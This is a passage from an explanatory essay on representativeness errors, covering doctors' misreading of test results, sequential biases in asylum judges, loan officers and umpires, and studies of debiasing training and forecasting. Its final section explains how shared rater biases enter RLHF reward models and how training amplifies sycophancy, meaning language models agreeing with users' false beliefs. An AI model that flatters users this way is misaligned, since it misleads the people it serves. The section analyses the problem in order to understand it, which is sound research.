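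This shortcut fails when the numbers are less extreme. Suppose the sketch of Jack fits engineers four times as often as lawyers. In the file with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the chance that he is an engineer is then 120 in 190, or 63%, although engineers are the smaller group. A test would have to include problems like this one to show that people's intuitions now give base rates the right weight. The conjunction problems have less of this weakness, because the single statement can never be less probable than the combined one. But people can still learn to recognise the layout of the question without getting any better at judging a medical diagnosis or a political forecast with an added detail.

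The same cause may explain why these results differ from Neilens'. Boissin and colleagues explained one type of problem and then tested that type, so people had a specific answer to remember, and a few minutes of practice may be enough to make that automatic. Neilens taught a general rule and then asked people to rate arguments about various subjects, so they still had to recall the rule and apply it.

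### How closely the tests resemble the lessons

Most of the evidence that short training works comes from tests that resemble the lesson. Fong and Nisbett changed the topic from sport to ability testing, but the students still read short written stories that required the same rule. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer changed the story but kept the structure, so students could always look for the same three numbers. Their results show that people can remember a method for three months when a problem clearly requires it.

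Training helps less when its connection to the test is less obvious. Truong's lesson lost nearly half its benefit without a hint, although people had finished it less than an hour earlier. In the game with simulated data, the test looked least like the training, and there was no measurable transfer. The 1986 telephone survey is a partial exception, but its students had taken a whole course.

A course is longer than a short lesson, and it also returns to the same rule with many examples over several months, which gives students practice in noticing where the rule applies. Neilens, reviewing earlier research on teaching, describes lessons that failed to transfer because they taught people a strategy without explaining why it was useful or when to use it. A lesson that covers only one type of problem and its solution almost inevitably leaves out when to use the method, because students never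 have to decide whether it applies.

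## Do professionals make these errors in their own field?

Most doctors give the wrong answer to a simple question about a positive test, and experienced doctors do hardly better than trainees. A doctor may interpret thousands of test results in a career, far more practice than any statistics course offers, but this seems to do little to teach doctors to allow for base rates. Asylum judges, loan officers, baseball umpires and obstetricians let one case influence the next, although the effect is usually small.

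### What does a positive test mean?

In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals to estimate the chance that a person who tests positive for a disease actually has it. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, the test has a false positive rate of 5%, and nothing is known about the person's symptoms.

The answer is about 2%. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, assuming the test never misses a case. Of the 999 healthy people, about 50 also test positive, so 1 of the roughly 51 people with a positive result has the disease.

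Only 11 of the 60 got this right, and the most common answer was 95%. *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues, 2014) repeated the question, and 14 of 61 respondents answered correctly, while 27 said 95%. Greenspun (2015), in a blog post named after the article, concluded that doctors had not improved in 30 years. The share of correct answers rose from 18% to 23%, but with such small groups the true change could be anything from a 10-point fall to a 19-point rise.

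People who answer 95% seem to ignore the base rate and subtract the false positive rate from 100%. But some may have read "a false positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong, which would make 95% the correct answer. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, avoided this ambiguity in a survey of 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors. The survey question instead used the standard medical term "specificity", the share of healthy people who test negative, and gave it as 95%. The median answer was still 95%.

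### Estimates for ordinary patients

Morgan and colleagues also described four patients like those practitioners often see. For each, the practitioners estimated the chance of disease before a test and after a positive or negative result. The table compares their median estimates with the range the researchers drew from published evidence.

| Disease and test | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: estimate | After a positive result: evidence | After a positive result: estimate |
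|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Breast cancer (mammogram) | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| Poor blood flow to the heart (exercise stress test) | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection (urine culture) | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |

The practitioners overestimated every one of these probabilities. Base-rate neglect was part of the reason, but they also had to estimate the base rate themselves, and their estimates were far too high before they saw any test result.

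To separate the two mistakes, Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each person's estimates before and after the test. For a positive mammogram, the median ratio was 44, compared with 13 to 33 in the published evidence. If the practitioners had used the correct base rate of 0.3% with a ratio of 44, their estimate would have been about 12%. If they had used their own base rate of 5% with the published ratios, it would have been 41% to 63%, close to the 50% they actually gave. Most of the error therefore came from the wrong base rate.

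The stress test shows the opposite pattern, with practitioners mainly overestimating how informative the test was. Their median ratio was 21, while the correct one is between 2 and 2.7. Even starting from their own figure of 10%, the correct ratio would have raised their estimate only to about 23%, not 70%.

Experience made little difference. The trainee doctors, who had a median of 1.5 years in practice, gave a median estimate of 60% after a positive mammogram, compared with 50% for fully qualified doctors. But the qualified doctors did worse on the urine culture, with a median of 90% compared with 77.5%, and both groups answered 95% to the question based on the 1978 study.

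The survey may exaggerate the problem. Many of the practitioners worked in academic hospitals, where patients are often sicker, so they may have assumed higher base rates from experience. That explains the mammogram answers less well, because the question described a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors at an annual visit. Doctors may also make good decisions without thinking in percentages. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine", and it can be sensible to prescribe antibiotics when pneumonia is only moderately likely. But 78% said they would treat the heart patient after a positive stress test, when the chance of disease was at most 11%.

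The overestimates also occur outside the United States. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors interviewed in Istanbul in 2021 and 2022 gave estimates that were too high in all six scenarios. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier research in which clinicians solved only about 10% of such problems when the information was given as conditional probabilities. None of these surveys included similar people outside medicine, so they cannot show whether medical experience reduces the error.

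### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Surveys only show what professionals say they would do. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for the gambler's fallacy in professionals' actual decisions. A judge who has just granted asylum may feel that another strong case is unlikely to follow so soon, and so begin the next case expecting to deny it. This expectation could decide the outcome if the evidence is unclear.

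Chen and colleagues tested whether each decision depended on the one before it:

chance of granting asylum = β₀ + β₁ × previous decision + controls

The previous decision counts as 1 if the judge granted asylum and 0 if the judge denied it. If strong and weak cases arrive in random order and the judge considers only their merits, β₁ should be zero. A negative β₁ means the judge alternates between granting and denying more often than the cases justify.

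The test works only if the strength of one case is unrelated to the strength of the next. American immigration courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge generally hears them in order of arrival. If a war brought many strong cases at once, consecutive decisions would be more alike, which would hide any alternation rather than create it. Chen and colleagues also adjusted for each judge's usual grant rate and for recent decisions by other judges in the same court.

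Chen and colleagues analysed 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. Judges granted asylum in 29% of cases on average, but were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant it if they had granted it in the previous case. When the researchers excluded judges who granted or denied nearly every application, the gap reached 3.3 points in some subgroups. This is the largest of several estimates, so it may overstate the usual effect even among the remaining judges.

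The share of decisions that change is smaller than the gap. If a judge would normally grant half of all applications, a gap of 3.3 points means the judge grants about 48.4% after a previous grant and 51.7% after a denial. The previous decision therefore changes the outcome in about 1.7% of cases, which Chen and colleagues round to 2%. For the full sample, the same calculation gives about 2 decisions in 1,000. That share is small, but a refused applicant may face imprisonment or death in their home country.

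In an experiment in India, researchers who knew which loans were good gave the loan officers files in random order. Among officers who received a flat fee and did not approve or reject nearly everything, up to 9% of decisions were reversed because of the previous decision. This implies a gap of at least 18 percentage points, much larger than the judges' gap.

When a baseball batter does not swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area defined by the rules. Pitchers do not choose their pitches at random, so Chen and colleagues used camera records to compare calls on pitches in the same place. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the zone, where the right call is less obvious. The study covered 1.5 million pitches, according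 to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46*, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Is it really the gambler's fallacy?

Professionals could alternate for other reasons, such as a private limit on how many applications to grant. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing judges' decisions after a grant followed by a denial with those after a denial followed by a grant. Both sequences contain one grant, so a judge with a limit should treat the next applicant the same way after either. Instead, decision-makers reacted most strongly against their latest decision.

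Umpires showed the effect at least as strongly when the previous call had been obvious and correct, so that they had no need to compensate the same team for a doubtful strike by calling a ball. Judges and umpires might also alternate their decisions to look fair to other people who believe in the gambler's fallacy. The loan officers had less reason to do this, because they knew that only accuracy affected their pay and that their decisions had no effect on real loans.

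Chen and colleagues could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary application looks weak because the previous one was strong. This would produce the same alternation in decisions as the gambler's fallacy, but the gambler's fallacy leads people to expect a weaker case before they see it, whereas a contrast effect begins only when they compare the two cases. If contrast were the cause, applicants should fare worse after an outstanding application than after one that only just succeeded. Chen and colleagues found no such difference among judges or loan officers, but they measured case quality imperfectly and could have missed it.

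The alternation was weaker among more experienced judges and loan officers. Experience may not be the cause, however, because judges who stay in the job for many years may differ from those who leave. The evidence on incentives is better, because the researchers randomly assigned how each loan officer was paid. The alternation was significantly weaker among officers with stronger rewards for accuracy.

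Rewards may have reduced errors without changing what the officers believed. An officer who studies a file closely has less need to guess its quality, and so makes fewer mistakes even if they still feel that a bad application is due. Loan officers who spent longer on a file did alternate less between approving and rejecting. Errors from the gambler's fallacy could therefore return whenever the same officers are in a hurry or the file is unclear.

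### Switching delivery methods after a complication

Health economist Manasvini Singh studied how complications in one delivery affect a doctor's choice of method for the next, and published the results in *Science* in 2021. The study covered more than 86,000 births over 21 years at two academic hospitals, Singh explains in The Conversation article *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*. When a patient had complications, her doctor was more likely to use the other delivery method for the next patient. After a caesarean with complications, for example, doctors were about 3.4% more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery.

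Singh compares this with "win-stay/lose-shift", which means repeating a choice until it goes wrong and then trying another. Researchers have also observed this rule in bees, rats and monkeys, according to Medical Xpress (2021). It can be a good rule for someone who knows little about the options, but one more birth should barely change an experienced doctor's estimate of the risk. If 50 of a doctor's 500 vaginal deliveries have had complications, another complication raises the rate only from 10% to 10.2%.

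This is nearly the opposite of the gambler's fallacy. A doctor who thought bad luck was due to change would expect the next delivery to go well and would have no reason to switch. But in both cases a professional reads too much into a very small sample.

The next patient's medical needs should not depend on what happened to the previous one, so differences between patients probably don't explain the switching. Conditions on the ward are harder to exclude. A staff shortage that lasted all night might cause complications in one birth and make a caesarean more likely in the next. It would not easily explain why doctors also switched from caesareans to vaginal deliveries, although a complicated operation might do so by keeping the operating theatre busy. Inexperience does not seem to explain the switching either, since *The heuristics of childbirth* reports that it was also common among more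 experienced doctors.

The study does not show what the doctors were thinking. In Quartz's *Previous deliveries influence a doctor's choice of a C-section*, Singh suggested that each doctor has a personal threshold for performing a caesarean, and that a complicated vaginal delivery may lower it slightly. A doctor could know that the risk has not changed and still want to avoid another frightening birth. The study is therefore good evidence that past cases influence experienced doctors, but weaker evidence that the cause is a mistake about probability.

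### When does experience build sound intuition?

Some professionals do develop excellent intuition. Gary Klein, a psychologist, had studied fire commanders who could quickly recognise what to do without comparing several options, while Kahneman had spent his career studying mistakes. They expected to disagree about experts, but Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a shared answer. People can develop reliable intuition under two conditions:

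- The environment is regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen.
- People have enough practice to learn those signs, with prompt and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though they could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses had used, including some not yet in the medical literature.

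Professionals can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease and seemed to confirm his predictions.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that studies of experts gave conflicting results because they covered different kinds of task. Researchers who found poor judgement had mostly studied fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who found skill had studied fields such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau's examples of good performance included chess masters, livestock judges and accountants, and his examples of poor performance included stockbrokers, personnel selectors and court judges. Doctors, nurses and auditors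 appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions when they predict tomorrow's rain. The atmosphere follows regular patterns, and forecasters know by the next evening whether it rained. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 200 days can check whether it rained on about 140 of them. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart et al., 1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that forecasters did better than a forecasting model then in use. Forecasters are less successful with hail, perhaps because it is rarer and they get less practice predicting it.

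A family doctor who suspects pneumonia finds it harder to learn. Medicine is fairly regular, so the first condition holds, but the feedback may be poor. If the doctor prescribes antibiotics and the patient recovers, the illness may have been pneumonia or something milder that would have cleared up anyway. Either way, the recovery can seem to confirm the diagnosis. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, 73% of practitioners said they would prescribe antibiotics even after a negative X-ray, so they would rarely see what happens to such patients without treatment. This could explain why they thought pneumonia was so common, although the survey did not test whether practitioners with better feedback gave better estimates.

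Doctors cannot judge which of their judgements are sound by how confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein point out that people often feel confident because their information fits together well, even when it is poor evidence. A doctor who is rightly confident about recognising a very sick patient may feel just as confident when misjudging what a positive mammogram means.

The two conditions do not fully explain the results for judges and umpires. Asylum judges seldom get clear feedback on whether they were right, yet those with more experience alternated less. They may have developed firmer standards for each case without learning anything about chance. Umpires make tens of thousands of calls under fixed rules, which should be ideal for learning. But the effect of the previous call is too small for them to notice. If half of all calls were strikes, an umpire would need to compare about 18,000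 calls made after a strike with 18,000 made after a ball to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 percentage points in the strike rate. Even with perfect feedback on each call, umpires would not see this pattern unless someone analysed the calls together.

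## Does training carry over to real decisions?

Most studies described so far tested people on written problems much like the ones they had just practised. The telephone survey about sport was an exception, but the people surveyed were explaining a rookie's bad season, not making a decision. Two later lines of research came closer to real decisions. In one, business students who had played an educational game made better choices in a case they hadn't been told was a test, although the bias involved was not a representativeness error. In the other, a forecasting tournament, an hour or less of training improved people's forecasts of world events by about 6% to 12%. IARPA, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, paid for both the game and the tournament.

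### Games and videos about bias

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in Pittsburgh that compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. Each experiment covered three biases.

The first experiment dealt with confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support one's existing beliefs), the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) and the fundamental attribution error (attributing people's behaviour to their character when their situation is the cause). The second dealt with anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information one receives), projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) and representativeness. Its representativeness questions covered base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, sample-size neglect and the gambler's fallacy.

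In the videos, a narrator defined each bias, showed examples and suggested remedies, such as considering base rates. In the games, players solved a mystery and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each level, experts explained the biases and players saw how biased their decisions had been. Players then did practice problems with immediate feedback. The games also taught some formal rules, including the conjunction rule and the greater reliability of large samples.

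Everyone took a test before the training and another straight afterwards. They took a third online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. Each test had different questions. The table shows the average fall in bias in the second experiment, in standard deviations.

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, 12 weeks later | Video, at once | Video, 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
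| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Representativeness improved most, perhaps because people can learn a definite rule for many of these questions. Averaged over the three biases, players' bias scores fell by 32% immediately and were still 24% lower after 12 weeks. Video viewers' scores fell by 26% immediately and were still 19% lower after 12 weeks.

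Knowing about a bias was partly separate from avoiding it. Straight after training in the second experiment, people who had watched the video scored 74 out of 100 at identifying biases in short descriptions, compared with 63 for those who had played the game. Yet the players gave less biased answers overall. Twelve weeks later, both groups had fallen to about 51 on the identification test but had kept roughly three-quarters of their reduction in bias.

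There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from having taken a similar test before. The first experiment gives some evidence of transfer, because players also improved on three types of confirmation-bias problem the game had not taught. But these were written problems, and people knew their judgement was being studied.

### An unannounced business case

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed that clue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. HEC Paris, a business school, offered its graduate students free training to improve their "managerial decision-making ability", and nearly all of them signed up. The training was the game from the first Pittsburgh experiment, and the sessions were spread over 20 days.

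The students also solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes. The case was not on the syllabus, the teacher had nothing to do with the game, and nobody mentioned a connection. Sellier and colleagues compared students who had already played the game by then with students who had not. After leaving out those who might have seen the case before, they had 182 trained and 108 untrained students.

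Each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. Racing looked attractive unless the engine was likely to fail. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed in past races, and alone it suggested no clear link between temperature and failure. A second graph showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. Together, the graphs showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after take-off on a cold morning in 1986.

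Of the untrained students, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the trained students, a difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 24). *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally described trained students as 29% less likely to race, but these shares give 19%, the figure now in its abstract on the publisher's website.

The students chose their own training sessions, so the better decision-makers may have chosen earlier ones. The trained group did score slightly higher on a short test of whether people question their first answer. The difference in decisions remained significant after adjusting for this score, grades and admission test scores. Sellier and colleagues also ran the comparison on only the students who trained within a day before or after the case, since these students should be more alike. Of these, 50% of those who had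 already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not, but the untrained group had only 14 students.

It is less clear that the benefit lasted. Among the 57 students who had played at least six weeks before the case, 63% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues point out that this is not significantly worse than the 57% among students who had played more recently. But it is also not significantly better than the 72% among untrained students. The sessions ran for only 20 days, so the students with the longest gaps must have done the case well after training ended, probably in different classes from most of the untrained students. Differences between classes could therefore have hidden or exaggerated a lasting effect.

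It is also somewhat unclear what the students learned. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, which is consistent with less confirmation bias. However, they did not write significantly more arguments against racing, and they paid no more attention to temperature, which was the key to the case. The game may have made them more cautious in general. Sellier and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how confident the students were, and the effect remained. But confidence in a decision is not the same as willingness to take risks, and withdrawing was both the correct choice and the safe one. A second case in which the bold choice was correct would have separated reduced bias from general caution.

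The students made a decision in a realistic but hypothetical exercise that tested confirmation bias. The exercise therefore gives no direct evidence that people taught about base rates or sample size will apply those ideas at work.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasts of real events allow a different kind of test, because nobody knows the answer when people make them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition in which teams of researchers tried to produce the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them over four forecasting seasons between 2011 and 2015.

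The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, take the difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Then square the differences and add them up. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that Russia will test a long-range missile by a certain date, and therefore a 30% chance that it will not. If Russia does test one, the score is:

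(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

If Russia does not, the score is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens, and a forecast of 100% for the wrong outcome scores 2.

The score rewards people for stating what they believe. If the chance of a test is 70%, a forecaster who says so will average 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. One who claims to be certain of a test will score 0 if it happens and 2 if it doesn't, for a worse average of 0.60.

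Forecasters could revise their forecasts until a question closed. Each forecast stood until they replaced it, and the final score was the average of the daily scores.

### An hour of training for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none. The training never took more than about an hour. Its main lesson on base rates was to look for a comparison class, a group of similar past cases, and check how often the event had occurred in it. The training also covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models, updating forecasts in proportion to new evidence, and common biases.

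The project's researchers illustrated comparison classes with the American claim before the 2003 invasion that Iraq very probably had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, about 26 of the world's 194 countries (13%) had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did 3 of the 18 in the Middle East (17%). These base rates are only a starting point, since the intelligence agencies also had evidence about Iraq itself. By Bayes' rule, raising the probability from 17% to 90% required evidence that was 45 times as likely to turn up if Iraq had the weapons as if it did not.

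In the first season, one group studied these methods and another had "scenario training", which taught people to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases. The project combined the two in the second season and later added lessons on politics.

| Season | Average Brier score, untrained | Average Brier score, trained | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
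| 2011–12, scenario training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The training helped in every season, but only slightly. If a forecaster always gave the correct outcome the same probability, a fall from 0.42 to 0.38 would mean raising that probability from 54% to 56%. But the course was very short, and experts find these questions hard. Trained forecasters were ahead at both the beginning and the end of each season, so the benefit did not fade within weeks.

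In the first season, scenario training worked as well as the course that taught base rates, even though it had much less to do with comparison classes. This makes it harder to credit the lesson on base rates for the improvement. Either the two courses helped in different ways, or both mainly encouraged people to think more carefully.

In the last season, trained forecasters could tick boxes when explaining a forecast to show which of the taught principles they had used. Those who ticked "comparison classes" tended to be more accurate. But they chose when to use the method, and it may be easiest to use on questions that are easy to forecast anyway. Forecasters ticked that box for only 580 of 6,714 explanations (about 9%), although their course had recommended the method and it was listed among the boxes.

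### Practice, teams and selection

The project used several methods besides training. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that probability training, teamwork and "tracking" (putting the best forecasters together in elite groups) each made forecasts more accurate. Their measures included calibration, which is good if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The project also used statistical algorithms to combine people's forecasts, so its victory in the tournament is weak evidence of how much training helped.

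The scores in the table come from people who forecast alone, so teamwork cannot explain the difference. Moving the top forecasters into elite groups should not explain it either, because the project took the top 2% from both the trained and untrained groups. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that general ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy. Random assignment should have spread these qualities evenly across the groups, and training still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for ability.

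The effect of practice is harder to separate from that of training. The total number of forecasts per person was similar in the two groups, and untrained forecasters who returned for the second season did no better than untrained newcomers, with both scoring 0.39. But trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often. In the third season they made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for the others. The Brier score covers every day that a question is open, so forecasters who react quickly to news do better. The researchers' analysis linked part of the benefit of training to these revisions in the first and third seasons. That part is a real effect of the course, but it has more to do with diligence than with a better sense of probability.

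Selection could also have affected the results, because the researchers counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a season. If the course drove away some weaker forecasters, the trained group would look better than it should. Returning forecasters had already passed through this filter in an earlier season. Among newcomers alone, the improvement was 10% in the second season, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth, and none of these differences was statistically significant by itself. But all three favoured training, and the first season, when everyone was new, showed a clear benefit.

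### How strong is the case for transfer?

Sceptics think training teaches people to correct a bias when something reminds them to look for it, but that such reminders are rare in real life. Sellier and colleagues attribute this view to Kahneman. Skills learned on the job can be just as narrow. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters judged the chance of rain accurately but were overconfident about general knowledge.

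In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for studies of whether the effects of bias training last or transfer to real settings. They included studies that measured a bias at least two weeks after training, or that measured behaviour in a realistic setting, on a task unlike the training, when people didn't know they were being observed. Only 12 articles qualified. All 12 tested whether the effects lasted, but only one, the business case of Sellier and colleagues, tested transfer. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

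The 12 articles on lasting effects also cover a narrow range of training and biases. Eleven tested games or videos, often on the same few biases. Of the 17 experiments in the 12 articles, five measured representativeness as a single bias, one measured base-rate neglect, and one measured insensitivity to sample size. In one article, a video and a different game from the one in Pittsburgh each reduced representativeness errors for 12 weeks. This supports the earlier result, but the test questions were again written to reveal the bias.

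Part of the shortage comes from the review's inclusion rules. Korteling and colleagues left out studies that measured general improvement in performance instead of a named bias, so they excluded the 1991 experiment in which Fong and Nisbett retested students after two weeks. The forecasting results don't fit their definition either, because a Brier score measures accuracy, not a particular bias. Both are still relevant to whether training improves decisions. Korteling and colleagues also cite the 1986 article by Fong and colleagues as evidence that abstract knowledge about biases is not enough, although the lesson in that article taught a statistical rule and people reasoned better afterwards.

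These studies weaken the sceptics' case but do not refute it. The forecasters predicted real events for months, but they knew that their probabilities would be scored and that the course was meant to help, so they did not have to notice for themselves that statistics applied. The business students had to notice that their training applied, but they were tested on a classroom exercise about another bias. The researchers say in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* that one field experiment is not enough. The benefits of the courses in natural frequencies lasted well, but the tests supplied the base rates.

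A stronger test would give randomly chosen doctors or loan officers a course on base rates and small samples, then compare their ordinary decisions with those of untrained colleagues some months later. Hospitals and banks already keep many of the necessary records. The main difficulty would be collecting enough decisions. If 10% of untrained loan officers' decisions were wrong and training cut this to 9%, researchers would need about 13,500 decisions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more if each officer's decisions tended to be alike.

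## How does a rater's judgement become a reward, and which errors can enter?

If raters share a bias, training a model on their preference labels can amplify that bias's effects. Raters seem to favour some answers for how they look. Whether the representativeness heuristic causes this is less certain, because nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### From two answers to a reward

Developers use preference labels mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers first train a language model to follow instructions, before using any preference labels. They then fit a reward model to the labels and train the language model to get high rewards.

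RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use to refine a language model. For some tasks, such as code and mathematical proofs, a program can check the answer instead of a rater. Raters' mistakes therefore matter most for answers that a program cannot check.

Raters usually compare answers instead of scoring them. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, rankings tend to be easier to collect because people find it hard to give an answer a single score and do so inconsistently. But a comparison records only which answer the rater chose, not why, or how much better they thought it was.

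To turn these choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The logistic function converts the gap between two answers' rewards into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefer A, the gap between the rewards is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Developers adjust the reward model until the chances it implies fit the raters' labels as closely as possible.

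### Random error and shared bias

Suppose A is a short, accurate answer and B is a long, confident answer with a mistake. A is truly better by 1.0, so 73% of careful raters choose it.

Suppose that 10% of labels flip at random, perhaps because some raters lose concentration. The share of labels that favour A becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27%, or about 68%. A reward model fitted to these labels still scores A higher, but by about 0.8 instead of 1.0.

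A shared bias can do more damage. Suppose no labels flip, but every rater gives B a bonus of 1.5 for being long and confident. They choose as if the gap were 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so only 38% choose A, and the reward model scores B higher even though it is the worse answer.

The table shows how often a majority of raters would choose the accurate answer.

| Number of raters | No errors | 10% of labels flipped | Shared bonus of 1.5 |
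|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 38% |
| 25 | 99% | 97% | 10% |
| 101 | over 99% | over 99% | under 1% |

Adding raters almost eliminates the effect of random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. By the law of large numbers, the judgement of a larger sample comes closer to the judgement of all raters, so when they share a bias, adding more of them only makes the wrong result more certain.

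Developers seldom ask 101 people about the same pair, but the same thing can happen across many pairs. A reward model gives similar scores to similar answers, so if raters favour long answers in thousands of different comparisons, it can learn to score longer answers higher in general.

A shared bias does not always reverse the order. If the bonus for B were 0.5, A would still lead by 0.5, and 62% of raters would choose it. The bias matters most when the answers are close in quality.

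Raters can also share a bias without influencing one another. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that stressful working conditions could change which answers raters prefer, and they set out a plan for testing this. If stress pushed most raters in the same direction, averaging their ratings would not remove the effect.

### How training can enlarge a bias

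In the last step, developers train the language model towards high rewards while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this step, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give answer A or answer B. The table shows how often it would give the accurate answer, A, after training.

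| Strength of training (β) | Reward model fitted to randomly flipped labels | Reward model fitted to labels with the shared bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 12% |

Stronger training therefore moves the language model further towards the kind of answer the reward model scores higher. The answers shift the same way when developers leave the language model unchanged, generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. If half of the answers are like A, half are like B, and the reward model always scores those like B higher, then the best of eight will be like B unless all eight are like A, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening.

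Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They proved that, if the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes raters' choices, the reward model scores answers that agree higher, on average, than answers that correct the user exactly when the raters' log-odds favour agreement on average. The proof assumes unlimited labels, so collecting more would not remove this bias.

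The average log-odds can differ from a count of which answer wins more often. Suppose that in nine pairs of answers 60% of raters prefer the one that agrees with the user, and in a tenth pair 99% prefer the one that corrects the user. The log-odds for the nine mild preferences add up to 9 × 0.405, or about 3.6, while the one strong preference adds 4.6 in the other direction. The reward model would give correction a higher reward on average, although agreement won in nine of the ten pairs.

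Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the answer with the highest reward from several made a language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

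This experiment supports the claim that training enlarges a bias already present in the reward model. It does not show that the bias came from raters, because Shapira and colleagues started with trained reward models. The reward models also favoured the correction on most questions.

### Could raters be making the classic errors?

If raters prefer B to A because B resembles a typical correct answer, their choice looks like a case of representativeness. The resemblance is useful evidence when the writers are human, since people who know a subject tend to write about it fluently and in detail. It isn't useful when a language model writes the same way whether or not its facts are right. If 80% of a model's correct answers sound confident, and so do 80% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a confident tone is no evidence either way, like the sketch of Dick in the engineer and lawyer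 problem.

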